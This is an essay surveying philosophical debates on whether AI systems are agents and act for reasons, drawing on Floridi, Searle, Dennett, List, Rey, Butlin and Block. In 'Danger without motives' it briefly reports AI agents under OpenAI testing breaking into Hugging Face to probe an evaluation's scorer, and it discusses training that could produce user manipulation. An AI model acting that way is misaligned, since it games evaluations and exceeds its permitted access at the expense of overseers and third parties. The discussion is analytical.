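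An email filter is a simple software agent. It moves suspicious messages to a junk folder, empties the folder once a week without prompting, and adjusts which messages it treats as suspicious when the user moves one out of the folder. To the user, who sees only messages and folders, the filter's rules have then changed. The programmer sees a single learning rule that stays the same while the stored numbers it uses change. Under the programmer's description, the filter is not adaptable, and so it is not an agent.

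Floridi and Sanders accept this consequence. They hold that something is an agent only at a "level of abstraction", meaning a chosen set of observable features. People, too, are agents only at a level of abstraction. If we describe a learner driver particle by particle, she obeys the same physical laws before and after her lessons, and nothing in the description counts as a change of rules.

If being an agent depends on how someone describes the system, Searle can say that it is observer-relative, like being money. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, instead takes the criteria to pick out internal properties that make a system an agent whether or not anyone interprets it as one. Each reading has some merit. Once we have fixed the level, whether the system's rules change is a matter of fact, just as there is a fact about the quickest route to the station once we have decided whether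 to walk or drive. But we still need a reason for choosing one level over another besides the fact that it gives the answer we want.

### Do the criteria admit too much?

van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that Floridi and Sanders count far too many things as agents. They begin with a broad definition, on which an agent is anything that initiates a change in its environment, produces an effect on it or exerts power over it. They admit that on this definition a man called Jan does not differ from an earthquake. Van Lier replies that "agent" then tells us nothing that "cause" or "force" would not.

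This is a good objection to the opening definition, but the three criteria are narrower. They exclude earthquakes because an earthquake does not change the rules that govern how it shakes the ground. Floridi later made the same point about a sea wave, which affects the world but cannot learn to affect it for the better.

A river, for example, is harder to exclude, because it seems to meet all three criteria. It swells when it rains, its bank may collapse on a dry day when nothing has disturbed it, and each flood cuts the bed deeper, so that the same rainfall a year later sends the water along a different course. One could object that only the shape of the bed has changed, not the laws of erosion, but that objection would also exclude the email filter, since the programmer said much the same about it.

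The river has no goal, and Floridi and Sanders's criteria do not require one. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that minimal agency, by contrast, does require goal-directed behaviour. Adding a goal to the criteria would probably exclude the river and still include the filter, but it would also raise the question of whether the goal belongs to the filter or to its makers.

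Figà-Talamanca raises a similar worry using the example of the octopus. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms. When an octopus fetches food, the arm, not the brain, determines where to bend, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca argues that the arm is interactive, autonomous and adaptable but not an agent, because its movements make sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. On this view, AI systems relate to the people and organisations that use them as the arm relates to the octopus.

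The comparison fits a satnav, which has nothing to do unless someone is going somewhere. But something can be an agent even if its behaviour makes sense only as part of a larger whole. A goalkeeper is an agent, though a goalkeeper's behaviour makes little sense without the rest of the match. The important difference may be that the goalkeeper, unlike the octopus's arm, has ends apart from those of the larger whole. If so, we need to know whether a machine has any ends apart from its users', and we can't determine that from the three criteria.

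Van Lier proposes a narrower notion of agency, adapted from the philosopher Helen Steward, on which an agent is something that things can be "up to". A hungry animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat, how fast, and where to look for food. Its behaviour follows stable patterns, but it can always depart from them. Van Lier is undecided whether language models meet this standard. Their training might count as a personal history, and randomness in how they produce text makes them somewhat unpredictable. But it isn't clear that a model can decline to answer.

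The random element doesn't help much because, as Keshet argues, a random draw makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author. Van Lier also doesn't claim that anything is truly up to these systems, only that it is sensible to call them agents if things appear to be up to them. Searle would hardly object, since he thinks it natural to say that an automatic door "knows" when to open.

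Van Lier has a separate objection to the idea that language models act without intelligence. Van Lier argues that a model produces useful text only together with a user, who writes the prompt, checks the result and corrects it. The real agent is therefore the pair, and the user understands the text. This was a fair description of how people used chatbots in 2023, but it fits less well when a system works for days on a single instruction. Supervision also does not rule out agency, since a junior clerk whose manager assigns every task and checks every letter still writes the letters.

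### Agency without intelligence

Floridi's later work drops most of this theoretical apparatus and makes a bolder claim. Floridi gave an early version of it in a 2014 letter to The New York Review of Books, where he called Searle's review of his book *The 4th Revolution* "astonishingly shallow and misguided". He wrote that ordinary digital devices outperform us at more and more tasks despite being no cleverer than a toaster. He thought we should ask what our surroundings are enabling them to achieve.

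In his reply, Searle attacks what he takes to be Floridi's claim that reality itself is informational. He also objects to Floridi's ranking of the information revolution alongside those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, because those concerned things that exist whether or not anyone observes them. Searle and Floridi therefore argued about information and never about whether computers act, although Searle had denied in his review that superintelligent machines would have any agency.

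A few months after the release of ChatGPT, Floridi (2023) wrote in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that "we have liberated agency from intelligence." He argued that language models work statistically on the form of texts, not on their meaning, but can learn to perform better, partly through reinforcement learning. In his view, people had previously met such agency only in animals and, as they believed, in gods and spirits, but had now built something that could act successfully without needing to understand anything.

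Part of Floridi's evidence was that the models made silly mistakes. When asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, ChatGPT failed to answer "Laura". Floridi expected such mistakes to disappear as the models improved, and later models do answer such questions correctly. If the case against understanding had depended on these mistakes, it would have weakened as they disappeared.

By 2025 he was arguing from the machines' successes instead. In the Public Seminar interview he points out that a guest who finds clean dishes in the kitchen cannot tell whether the host or the dishwasher washed them, because the result is the same either way. He also imagines a machine assembling a million-piece jigsaw on a transparent screen. A person on one side sees Raphael's *School of Athens* taking shape and concludes that the machine must know which pieces are sky and which are buildings. But the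 pieces are all white on the machine's side, and it is only fitting shapes together.

The jigsaw example closely resembles the Chinese room and has a similar limitation. Floridi stipulates that the pieces are white on the machine's side, so the example illustrates his view of language models without supporting it. The dishwasher example supports suspending judgement. If we can't tell from clean dishes how they were cleaned, then fluent text is evidence neither for nor against understanding.

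Success alone does not show that a machine is an agent either. A dishwasher gets the dishes clean, but it is not an agent by the 2004 criteria because it never changes its own rules. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of one of Floridi's books, explains that for him a dishwasher succeeds because people have built a closed box around the task, and that AI succeeds because we are adapting more and more of the world to it in the same way. Floridi therefore still needs the 2004 criteria, or something like them, to identify which successful machines are agents.

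*Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a lecture abstract from Moritz College of Law, says that AI systems act effectively "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". For Davidson, an intentional action is one done for a reason, so a system without intentions does nothing for a reason. Floridi also calls the belief that AI understands a new animism, and compares it to supposing that trees have wishes and plans because they move and whisper. He and Searle therefore agree that machines do not act for reasons, but they disagree about whether something that has no reasons can still count as an agent.

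### Wong's complaint

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, thinks this question has had far too little attention. The field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines AI as the study of agents that perceive their environment and perform actions. According to Wong, it never defends the assumption that artificial systems are agents. Yet AI researchers are often cautious about saying that a machine understands anything. Wong suspects this difference is partly a historical accident. The Chinese room made people wary of claims about understanding, but no equally famous argument made them wary of claims about action.

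Wong lists Floridi's 2023 article among the works that take artificial agency for granted. This is a little unfair to Floridi, who had offered criteria for artificial agency in 2004, but the 2023 article doesn't apply them to language models.

According to Wong, the two issues are not very different. On most theories of action, agents act on reasons, and having reasons takes some understanding. Anyone who accepts such a theory and doubts that a machine understands should also doubt that it acts. The philosopher Tyler Burge, however, holds that even some single-celled organisms act, in a primitive sense, when the whole organism coordinates its behaviour. Wong accepts that researchers who mean agency of this kind are not applying a double standard. But they must then show that a given machine has it, without relying on the richer associations of the word "agency" with choice and purpose.

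Wong describes two ways of investigating whether a system is an agent: looking for the sort of internal organisation that agents have, and looking at behaviour. The first risks excluding anything not built like us. Relying on behaviour risks including too much, since people readily see agency even in simple geometric figures moving on a screen, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in a 1944 experiment. Wong concludes that we need both. If a system passed every behavioural test and we then found nothing inside it that could plausibly support agency, we would no longer consider it an agent.

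### Dung's profile of agency

Much of this disagreement comes from treating agency as something a system either has or lacks. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions instead:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks out certain states and maintains them when something disturbs them.
- Autonomy: it starts its own behaviour, and relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
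- Efficacy, or direct impact: it affects the world without needing someone else to carry out its decisions.
- Planning: it takes steps that are useful only because of what they make possible later.
- Intentionality, in the sense of intentional action: it acts for reasons.

Goal-directedness comes first because a system without goals is not an agent on this account. Dung sets a low bar for it. A system has a goal if crediting it with one helps us predict or understand its behaviour, and if the behaviour has a real pattern. By this standard bacteria and chess programs have goals, but a pocket calculator does not, because its behaviour does not consistently tend towards any particular state.

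A more demanding form of goal-directedness requires the system to represent how good various outcomes would be and which actions would lead to them. Psychologists test animals for this by, for example, training a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unappealing. If the rat presses less before it could learn that pressing now brings something unpleasant, its behaviour depended on the value of the outcome. If it presses as much as before, it was acting out of habit.

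The other four dimensions each require a minimal goal but are otherwise conceptually independent, so a system can score high on any of them and low on the rest. A robot that runs a warehouse at night might start work without waiting for an order, compare the likely results of different routes, learn where boxes tend to pile up, lift them itself and plan a week of deliveries. It would score well on the first four dimensions. But if it cannot consider whether an approaching lorry is a good reason to clear the loading bay, it may score low on the fifth. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, scores low on direct impact and high on everything else.

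Dung argues that a system acts for reasons if it meets a high standard. To meet it, the system must have beliefs, which are roughly informational states with some internal structure that it can combine with one another and with different desires, and that it revises in light of new evidence. It must also be able to reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them. Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without these abilities, and assumes that none of them requires consciousness, while admitting that this assumption is controversial.

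The first four dimensions concern what a system does and how it is organised, and Searle could accept that a machine scores high on all of them. Dung writes that a planning system must "understand" that an outcome would be useful, but the test is whether the system has learned to take steps that bring a benefit only later, and a program might pass it without understanding anything in Searle's sense. Only the fifth dimension explicitly requires beliefs. So skill at planning doesn't show that a machine acts for reasons, and a machine that doesn't act for reasons could still be more than a mere tool.

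However, Dung's account does not by itself favour Floridi's view, because it allows that some machine might score high on the fifth dimension too. Floridi rules this out for current systems because he thinks they work on syntax alone.

### Reasons for a smoke detector

There may be another way for reasons to apply to a machine that understands nothing. Watkins (2025), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues that there can be reasons for something to respond in a certain way even if it is not an agent. For example, there is a reason for a smoke detector to sound the alarm when smoke reaches it, and for a Venus flytrap to close when an insect touches it. These are normative reasons, which count in favour of a response and do not merely explain it. Most philosophers assume that only agents can have them.

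If Watkins is right, we can say more about machines than that their behaviour has causes. A faulty smoke detector might go off at random just as a fire breaks out. There is a reason for it to sound, but that isn't why it sounds. A working detector sounds because of the smoke, which is also the reason for it to sound. In this respect the working detector is like James going to church because it would please his mother, and the faulty one is like James going only to get out of the rain.

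The working detector still doesn't act for the reason, any more than a thermostat acts in light of the cold. Watkins's claim therefore lets defenders of agency without understanding say that a machine responded correctly or incorrectly, and even that it responded to a reason, but not that it acted for one. Watkins's own examples are not agents.

### Danger without motives

In his 2014 review, Searle argued that because superintelligent computers would have no real motivation, the prospect of their rising up and killing us all by themselves "is not a real danger". Hibbard replied that the danger lies in the computers' behaviour.

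Hibbard has the stronger argument, and Searle's own thought experiment supports it. If a program can behave like someone who understands Chinese without understanding it, we should expect that a program could also behave like someone with a malicious plan without having any malice. To rule out the danger, Searle would have to show that machines without real motives cannot behave as if they had them. That would be a surprising claim for him to make, given how much he concedes about behaviour elsewhere.

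The danger also doesn't require anything that looks like malice. Hibbard worries about a computer that distorts its own observations or alters the source of approval for its actions, for example by modifying the people who approve them. Suppose developers train a system to get high ratings from its users. If manipulating the users raises the ratings more than helping them does, the training may produce a manipulative system, even though no one, including the system, wishes the users harm. Hibbard adds that people competing with one another may be careless about such risks.

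One of Hibbard's criticisms misreads Searle. He quotes Searle as saying that if the inner processes are wrong, the resulting behaviour is irrelevant, and replies that Searle has this backwards. But Searle was discussing attempts to build an artificial brain that does what a real one does. For someone trying to reproduce a mind, behaviour without the right processes would be a failure, but that behaviour could still be harmful.

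Searle might say that he only meant to deny that the danger comes from the computers *themselves*, because if they have no motives, whatever harm they do is the fault of the people who built or used them. He may be right about blame, but when a badly designed dam bursts, the people in the valley are in danger even though the engineers are at fault. A machine that pursues a goal flexibly is also harder to guard against than a dam, because it may find another way when someone blocks the first. Dung's dimensions of goal-directedness and planning describe this kind of danger without attributing malice to the machine.

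If Searle is right that machines have no feelings or motives of their own, we shouldn't expect them to bear grudges or crave power for its own sake merely because a person in their place might. Predictions about a machine should start from how it works and what its training rewarded.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how hard it is to describe AI behavior without referring to motives. AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026), published by the independent evaluator METR, reported that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. The investigators relied partly on the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked (Greenblatt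 2026).

Searle and Keshet would have to treat "motivated" as a figure of speech. On their view, the agents wanted nothing, and the reasons they wrote down had meaning only for the people who read them. Floridi could say that the agents literally acted, and that their "motive" was the result their behaviour tended towards, with no intention behind it. On Dung's account, the agents plainly had goals in the minimal sense, but whether they acted for reasons depends on whether they had beliefs and could reflect on their reasons. Dung counts explicit verbal reasoning as possible evidence of this, so the written record would be relevant but not decisive. Philosophers who think that machines can have beliefs and goals may take "motivated" literally, if the right internal states guided the attack. Those who think that meaning depends on agency will ask whether the agents themselves had anything at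 stake in the score.

All of them can agree that the investigators drew a real distinction. Agents seeking the answers would have had little reason to continue once they had them, whereas agents trying to learn how the scorer worked would have kept looking. Someone who refuses to call either a motive still needs another word for the difference, because it affects what the agents would have done next.

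## The view that machines can have the beliefs and goals that action requires

Floridi holds that machines act even though they don't believe or want anything. Other philosophers agree with Davidson that acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire, or states that play the same roles, and they think a machine could have both.

Defenders of this view must disagree with Searle about content. Dennett denies that a system needs content independent of all interpretation, since he thinks people don't have it either. Christian List, Georges Rey and Patrick Butlin stay closer to common sense about belief, arguing that a machine with the right organisation might have beliefs and goals whether or not anyone describes it that way.

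### Dennett's intentional stance

To predict a chess computer's next move, we could calculate how current will flow through its circuits, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance, but nobody could finish the calculation before the game ended. If we knew the program, we could take the design stance and assume that the machine will work as designed. Or we could take the intentional stance by assuming that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then asking what a rational player would do in its place. If only one move gets the king out of check, we can predict that move without knowing the program or the circuits. According to *Dennett's Ark*, a review of his work in the London Review of Books, people take this stance constantly because it predicts better than the alternatives.

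In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. Realists think that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective condition inside a person that an observer can often make a good guess about. Interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent. Dennett borrows from both. He thinks it is an objective fact that the intentional stance works on some things and fails on others, but that nobody could detect beliefs without it.

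He illustrates this with Martians who can predict everything on Earth by calculating the movements of particles. A woman answers the telephone, and an Earthling who hears her side of the conversation gathers that her husband will be home within the hour, bringing his boss and a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop outside and that two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian could predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but would be baffled that the Earthling had done it with so little. The husband might take any of a dozen routes and stop at any of several shops. Dennett writes, in a passage from Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", whatever the physical details. A Martian who never took the intentional stance would miss something real about human beings.

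If this is all there is to having beliefs and desires, some machines plainly have them. We successfully predict what these machines do in this way, and being able to describe their circuits too makes no more difference than it does in the husband's case. Replying to Searle in The New York Review of Books, Dennett was happy to speak of "artificial intentionality, and none the worse for that".

### The trouble with thermostats

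The intentional stance also works on a thermostat. We can say that it closed the switch because it perceived the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought closing the switch would warm it. Dennett accepts this result, but Searle thinks it refutes the theory.

In the 1980 paper, Searle writes that the study of mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. He asks the reader to consider carefully what it would take for a thermostat, a lump of metal on the wall, to have real beliefs, which might be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He also argues that if thermostats have beliefs, minds are everywhere, and a theory that implies this can't explain how people differ from livers and light switches. He adds that the difference can't depend on the observer, because then anyone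 could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

Searle admits that he asserts the first point without argument, so Dennett can reasonably decline to accept it. A thermostat's belief might be a very marginal case of belief, just as a virus is a marginal case of a living thing. But it is fair to ask for a principled way to distinguish minds from light switches, and saying that we find the stance useful doesn't provide one.

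Dennett answers by imagining improvements to the thermostat. The simple version has so little to do with heat that we could connect the same device to the float in a water tank, and its "too cold" would become "too empty". Suppose engineers give it several ways of detecting cold, including a camera that detects the occupants shivering, and several ways of responding, such as ordering more fuel or asking someone to shut a window. With each addition, fewer interpretations of the device fit. Eventually only one is usable in practice, and by then, Dennett thinks, we may as well say that the device has beliefs about the temperature of this room. He doesn't think this becomes true at a precise point. He also thinks that a rival interpretation always remains possible in principle, which Searle would regard as conceding his point.

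*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the "unity condition". An animal in search of food may dig, climb or give chase, prompted by a smell on one occasion and a sound on another. These episodes are united by the fact that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some, and no single chemical explanation covers just these episodes. In a thermostat, by contrast, one mechanism accounts for every case. The metal cools, bends and closes the circuit, so attributing beliefs to the thermostat picks out no pattern that the mechanism doesn't already explain.

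This test seems roughly the right way to exclude thermostats. It also excludes hurricanes, because a hurricane doesn't reach the same end by different means when something blocks its path. It doesn't exclude machines as such, since it doesn't depend on what a system is made of.

### List on real agency

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a more realist version of Dennett's idea. List defines an intentional agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how things are to be or rank the possibilities. Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system by definition. List worries that this makes agency depend on the observer, and instead treats the stance's success as evidence of agency. Similarly,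 we believe in gravity because we can't explain the movements of physical things well without it, but gravity doesn't consist in our explanations.

The evidence is good only when the intentional explanation is clearly better than its rivals. List considers a chess computer that looks at every legal move and picks the one that scores highest. We could describe it as choosing, but we could also describe it completely as a rule that assigns exactly one next position to each position on the board. So List does not credit the chess computer, or the thermostat, with choice. But nobody can explain why millions of voters turned against a government without mentioning what they wanted and believed. List suggests that if an AI system were so complex that other explanations became practically impossible, we should credit it with choice, as we do people.

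That last step needs more support. Meteorologists can't predict the weather molecule by molecule either, but they explain it in terms of fronts and pressure, without attributing goals to it. An explanation in terms of beliefs and goals has to do better than both the circuit diagram and other high-level descriptions. It may well do so for a machine that keeps finding new routes to the same result, but we would need to check.

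List and Searle both think that we should credit a machine with a mind or with agency only where we need to in order to explain what it does, which is why Searle dismissed the robot as a mechanical dummy. They disagree about whether we still need to once we know the program. List points out that human beings are biophysical systems, and that it is right to describe them that way for some medical purposes, but it doesn't follow that nobody votes for a reason. Computers also have several levels of description, and software engineers could not do their work using only the lowest.

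List's main interest is free will, which on this account has three conditions:

- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Someone who plans a crime normally meets all three conditions, unlike a sleepwalker. The first and third come close to Davidson's account of acting for a reason. List gives two tests for causal control. My intention to vote yes makes the difference to my arm going up if I would not have raised it without the intention, and if I would also have raised it with the intention in other, similar circumstances. The exact state of my neurons fails the first test, because I would still have raised my arm if a few of them had fired differently. For a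 machine, we would ask whether its behaviour varies systematically with its goals and representations of the world, or only with details of the underlying computation.

The second condition looks harder for a machine to meet, since many programs are deterministic, meaning that the exact state of the computer allows only one thing to happen next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. For example, two slightly different electronic states might both count as "low battery, two routes open", while one leads a robot to turn left and the other leads it to turn right. Only one turn is possible given the exact electronic state, but both are possible given only what the robot represents and wants. List thinks that human choices are open in the same sense.

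Someone who believes real choice is incompatible with determinism will say that we have merely stopped looking at the details. But Davidson's account doesn't require alternative possibilities, so a machine might act for reasons even if List is wrong about them. List also doesn't think free agents have to be unpredictable. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and this is still a choice even though friends can easily predict it.

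Many AI systems do nothing until prompted, which might suggest that the agency belongs to the user. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He adds that a drone set to watch a coastline for months, dealing with threats nobody had defined in advance, would show a good deal of initiative. List also accepts that the criteria apply to companies and other organised groups. Some readers will think this makes the criteria too generous, although economists do explain what firms do by citing the firms' aims.

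### Is a language model only a parrot?

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that produce statistically likely strings of words without reference to their meaning. List takes the phrase to sum up two worries. The first is that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users, or to differently worded questions, which suggests that it has no settled beliefs. The second is that its training only reduces a "loss function", which measures how far its predictions are from the actual text, whether or not that text is true.

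List borrows a reply from the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Even if training rewards only good predictions, accurate beliefs might be a very good way to make them. Someone who has to get from Prague to Toronto is rewarded only for arriving, but will do much better with some true beliefs about airports. Similarly, a model predicting how a traveller's story continues would benefit from an internal state that tracks where the traveller is. Whether a given model has such states is largely an empirical matter, and List cites experiments in which researchers found representations of places and dates inside language models.

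This answers the worry about training, which makes the same mistake as Keshet by inferring what a model lacks from what its training rewarded. But the reply shows only that language models could have beliefs, and it doesn't address the inconsistency. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that agents built from language models are not "normal agents" that can sustain coherent goals in different contexts. They think extra memory and tools don't fix this, because the agents inherit the models' faults, such as inventing facts and being susceptible to prompts that get round their rules.

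List should take this objection seriously. If rewording a request is enough to change what a system seems to want, we can predict very little by saying that it wants something, and we have little evidence that it is an agent. But the objection applies more to some systems and goals than to others. A coding agent might be very inconsistent about politics but keep trying for hours to make a test pass, despite repeated failures. That persistence is evidence of a goal, even if the inconsistency shows that the agent has no political convictions.

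### Rey's modest mind

While Dennett and List start from behaviour and how best to explain it, functionalists start from the part each internal state plays in the system. The American philosopher Georges Rey defends a version of functionalism on which thinking consists of computation over representations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sketches a "modest mind" that perceives, draws deductive and inductive inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and its representations of the world, and handles a natural language by translating it into and out of its own internal code.

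Imagine a delivery robot built in this way. Its camera puts it into a state that stands for rain. From this and what it has stored about wet ground, it infers that the short path will be slippery. Its goal is to deliver a box of eggs unbroken, so it takes the longer path. If someone asks it in Chinese why it is late, it translates the question into its internal code, finds the states that led to the decision, and translates the answer into Chinese. Rey argues that to explain what such a system does, we would have to attribute to it the same things we attribute to an ordinary Chinese speaker.

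Rey reads Searle's room as working like a conversation manual that pairs questions with answers, and his theory never implied that using such a manual amounts to understanding. Unlike the delivery robot, the room has no goals of its own to consult and nothing to perceive. A defender of Rey can therefore agree with Searle about the room and still hold that the robot took the longer path because it was raining.

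Searle would reply that he could also work through the modest mind's program by hand, and that "rain" would be just another squiggle to him, because even an elaborate program is only syntax. But Rey thinks this confuses how we specify a state with what the state is like. A state may have a meaning even if the programmer specifies it without saying what it means. For example, a chemist could describe everything in a woman's brain without mentioning Kansas City, and she might still be thinking about it.

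On Rey's view, the meaning comes from how the states are organised and from their causal relations to the world. The robot's state stands for rain partly because rain normally produces it. Such relations don't depend on an interpreter. A photograph of Alan Turing is a photograph of him even if everyone who looks at it takes him for somebody else. But photographs have no beliefs, so a causal relation isn't enough, and Rey adds that the state must play the right part in inference and decision. Philosophers have not agreed on exactly which causal relations determine what a state is about, and until they do, Searle can say that this part of the theory has yet to be worked out.

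Searle's later argument that computation is observer-relative would undermine Rey's view at an earlier stage. If anything at all can count as running a program, then having the right computational organisation does not set a machine apart from other things. Searle claimed that some pattern of molecules in the wall behind him matched the structure of Wordstar, an early word processor. David Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland replied that running a program takes more than matching a pattern. A computer running Wordstar puts a "k" on the screen when someone presses the "k" key, and it would have put up a "j" if they had pressed "j" instead. Nobody can find a pattern in the wall that would have changed in the right way if the input had been different. Rey endorses Chalmers's reply.

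The reply is convincing, but limited. Whether a robot has the organisation of a modest mind depends on how it would behave under various conditions, and no interpretation can give a wall the same organisation. But the reply leaves open whether that organisation is enough for having beliefs, and Searle and Rey disagree about that.

### A robot at a junction

The Oxford philosopher Patrick Butlin looks for the relevant organisation in systems that researchers have already built. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he defends the custom of calling systems "agents" when they are trained by reinforcement learning but not when they are trained by supervised learning. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples paired with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". In reinforcement learning, it tries things out and receives rewards. Both kinds of system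 learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency by Dretske's criteria. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output leads to. Mislabelling one photograph does not make the next one easier to label, whereas a chess-playing system can learn to give up its queen because of what happens five moves later.

In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2023), Butlin goes further and argues that some of these systems can act for reasons, namely those that use a model of their environment to search ahead.

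To see why searching ahead might matter, imagine a robot at a junction in a warehouse. The left corridor leads to a charger, and the right corridor leads to parts the robot has to collect. The robot has learned to value going left at 10 and going right at 6. Then someone switches the charger off and tells the robot by message.

Suppose first that the robot only stores one value for each corridor and takes the corridor with the higher value. The message makes no difference to it. It goes left, gets no power, and lowers the stored value. If it moves the value a tenth of the way towards the reward it received, the value of going left drops from 10 to 9, then 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90, so the robot makes five pointless trips before it turns right. Researchers call this kind of learning "model-free".

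A "model-based" robot keeps two sorts of information apart. One is what each action is likely to lead to, and the other is how good each outcome would be. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* compares the first to knowing that a left turn will take you to Cedar Street, and the second to knowing how much you want to be there. The robot combines them when it has to decide:

Q(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × V(outcome)

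The robot calculates Q(a), the value of taking action a, by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability given a, and adding up the results. While the charger works, going left is certain to lead to charging, so its value is 1 × 10 = 10, compared with 1 × 6 = 6 for going right. When the message arrives, the probability that going left leads to charging drops to 0. Going left now leads only to a dead charger, which is worth nothing, so the value of going left is 0. Going right is still worth 6, so the robot turns right at once, even though it has never made a wasted trip to the left.

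The robot would also respond sensibly to less definite news. If the charger worked seven times in ten, going left would be worth 7, and the robot would go left. If it worked only half the time, going left would be worth 5, and the robot would collect the parts. If the robot's battery were nearly full, so that charging was worth only 2, it would go right even with a working charger. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* notes that a model lets a system adapt to new goals without repeating trial and error.

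This difference is a plausible mark of acting for a reason because the model-based robot has something like Davidson's pair of states. It acts on its probabilities and values together, with the probabilities playing the role of beliefs and the values the role of desires. Changing either can change what it does in a way that makes sense given the other. In the model-free robot, a single number plays both roles. We can't tell from a stored value of 10 whether the robot "thinks" the charger works or "likes" charging a great deal, because nothing in the robot corresponds to the distinction. When it goes left after the message, we can explain this by its past rewards, but no consideration makes sense of going left now. The rats in Dung's example, which press a lever less once the food has become unappealing, pass much the same test.

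A commenter in the online discussion *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* agrees that systems which search with a model are typically goal-directed, but thinks that powerful model-free systems usually are too. This may be true of goals in a broad sense. But Davidson's account requires separate states for what is the case and what would be good, and it doesn't follow that model-free systems have them.

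A more awkward problem is that the arithmetic is simple enough for a schoolchild to program the robot at the junction, and we can explain its behaviour completely by writing out the sum. It is no more an agent than the chess computer by List's standard. By Butlin's, a system that learns and searches ahead may act for reasons even if it only plays chess. Defenders of machine belief therefore disagree about a central case. Butlin seems right, since the difficulty of following the calculation shouldn't affect whether the robot turned right because of what it represented about the charger. But then a very simple program may be enough for acting for a reason, and Searle will ask how this is any better than attributing beliefs to thermostats.

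Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, offer a way to make this less alarming by treating agency as a cluster of capacities that come in degrees, such as representing the environment, having goals, assigning expected values to possible actions, planning, and learning from surprises. They see little reason to deny that a sponge larva swimming towards the light, or a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks it for dust, is a low-grade agent, provided we remember how much it lacks. On this approach, the robot at the junction has a little of the agency that a person has when she changes her plans.

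People also object that the robot's goals belong to its makers, who decided that charging was worth 10. Chai and Railton agree that humans still set most of the goals of AI systems, whereas people and other animals can revise even their ultimate ends. But a goal's origin doesn't determine whose it is now. Natural selection gave us our taste for sugar, yet the desire for cake is still ours. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a blog post on planning systems, adds that such a system is generally not trying to maximise its reward signal. A robot that has learned through rewards to value charging will head for chargers, whatever its designers hoped to achieve by rewarding it.

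### Block's look-up table

A model-free robot could easily pass the test at the junction without predicting anything. Suppose its sensors had always detected whether the charger was on, and it had stored a value of 10 for going left with the charger on and 0 for going left with it off. It would turn right as soon as the charger went off, exactly as the model-based robot does. We could expose the difference with a change that it had never encountered in training, such as a blocked corridor. But its designers could add entries for that too, and in principle for every other situation.

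Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), uses a machine of this sort to argue against the idea that intelligence is only a matter of what a system can do. He first makes that idea as strong as he can. He mentions a program of about two hundred lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. To avoid making intelligence depend on how gullible people are, Block considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any possible remark.

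He then imagines that programmers have written out every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth. It will respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a household appliance, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the conversations.

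We can give the robot a table of the same kind, which lists every series of messages and sensor readings it could encounter, along with the turn a model-based robot would make in response to each. The two robots would behave alike in every situation, but the one with the table would have no states that stood for the charger or for the value of reaching it.

No one could build such a table. If each person in a conversation had only a thousand sensible remarks to choose from, and the machine stored a single reply to each, thirty exchanges would require 10<sup>90</sup> entries, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So a real machine that can sustain long, unfamiliar conversations isn't working from a table, and the table gives us no reason to think that language models only appear intelligent. But Block only needs the machine to be conceivable, because if we can conceive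 of something that behaves intelligently in every circumstance and isn't intelligent, then intelligence is more than behaving intelligently.

One could object that the table only recites replies that people have prepared, and so doesn't really converse. This seems right, but it hardly helps someone who wants to judge by behaviour alone, since we can't tell a recitation from a conversation without knowing where the words come from.

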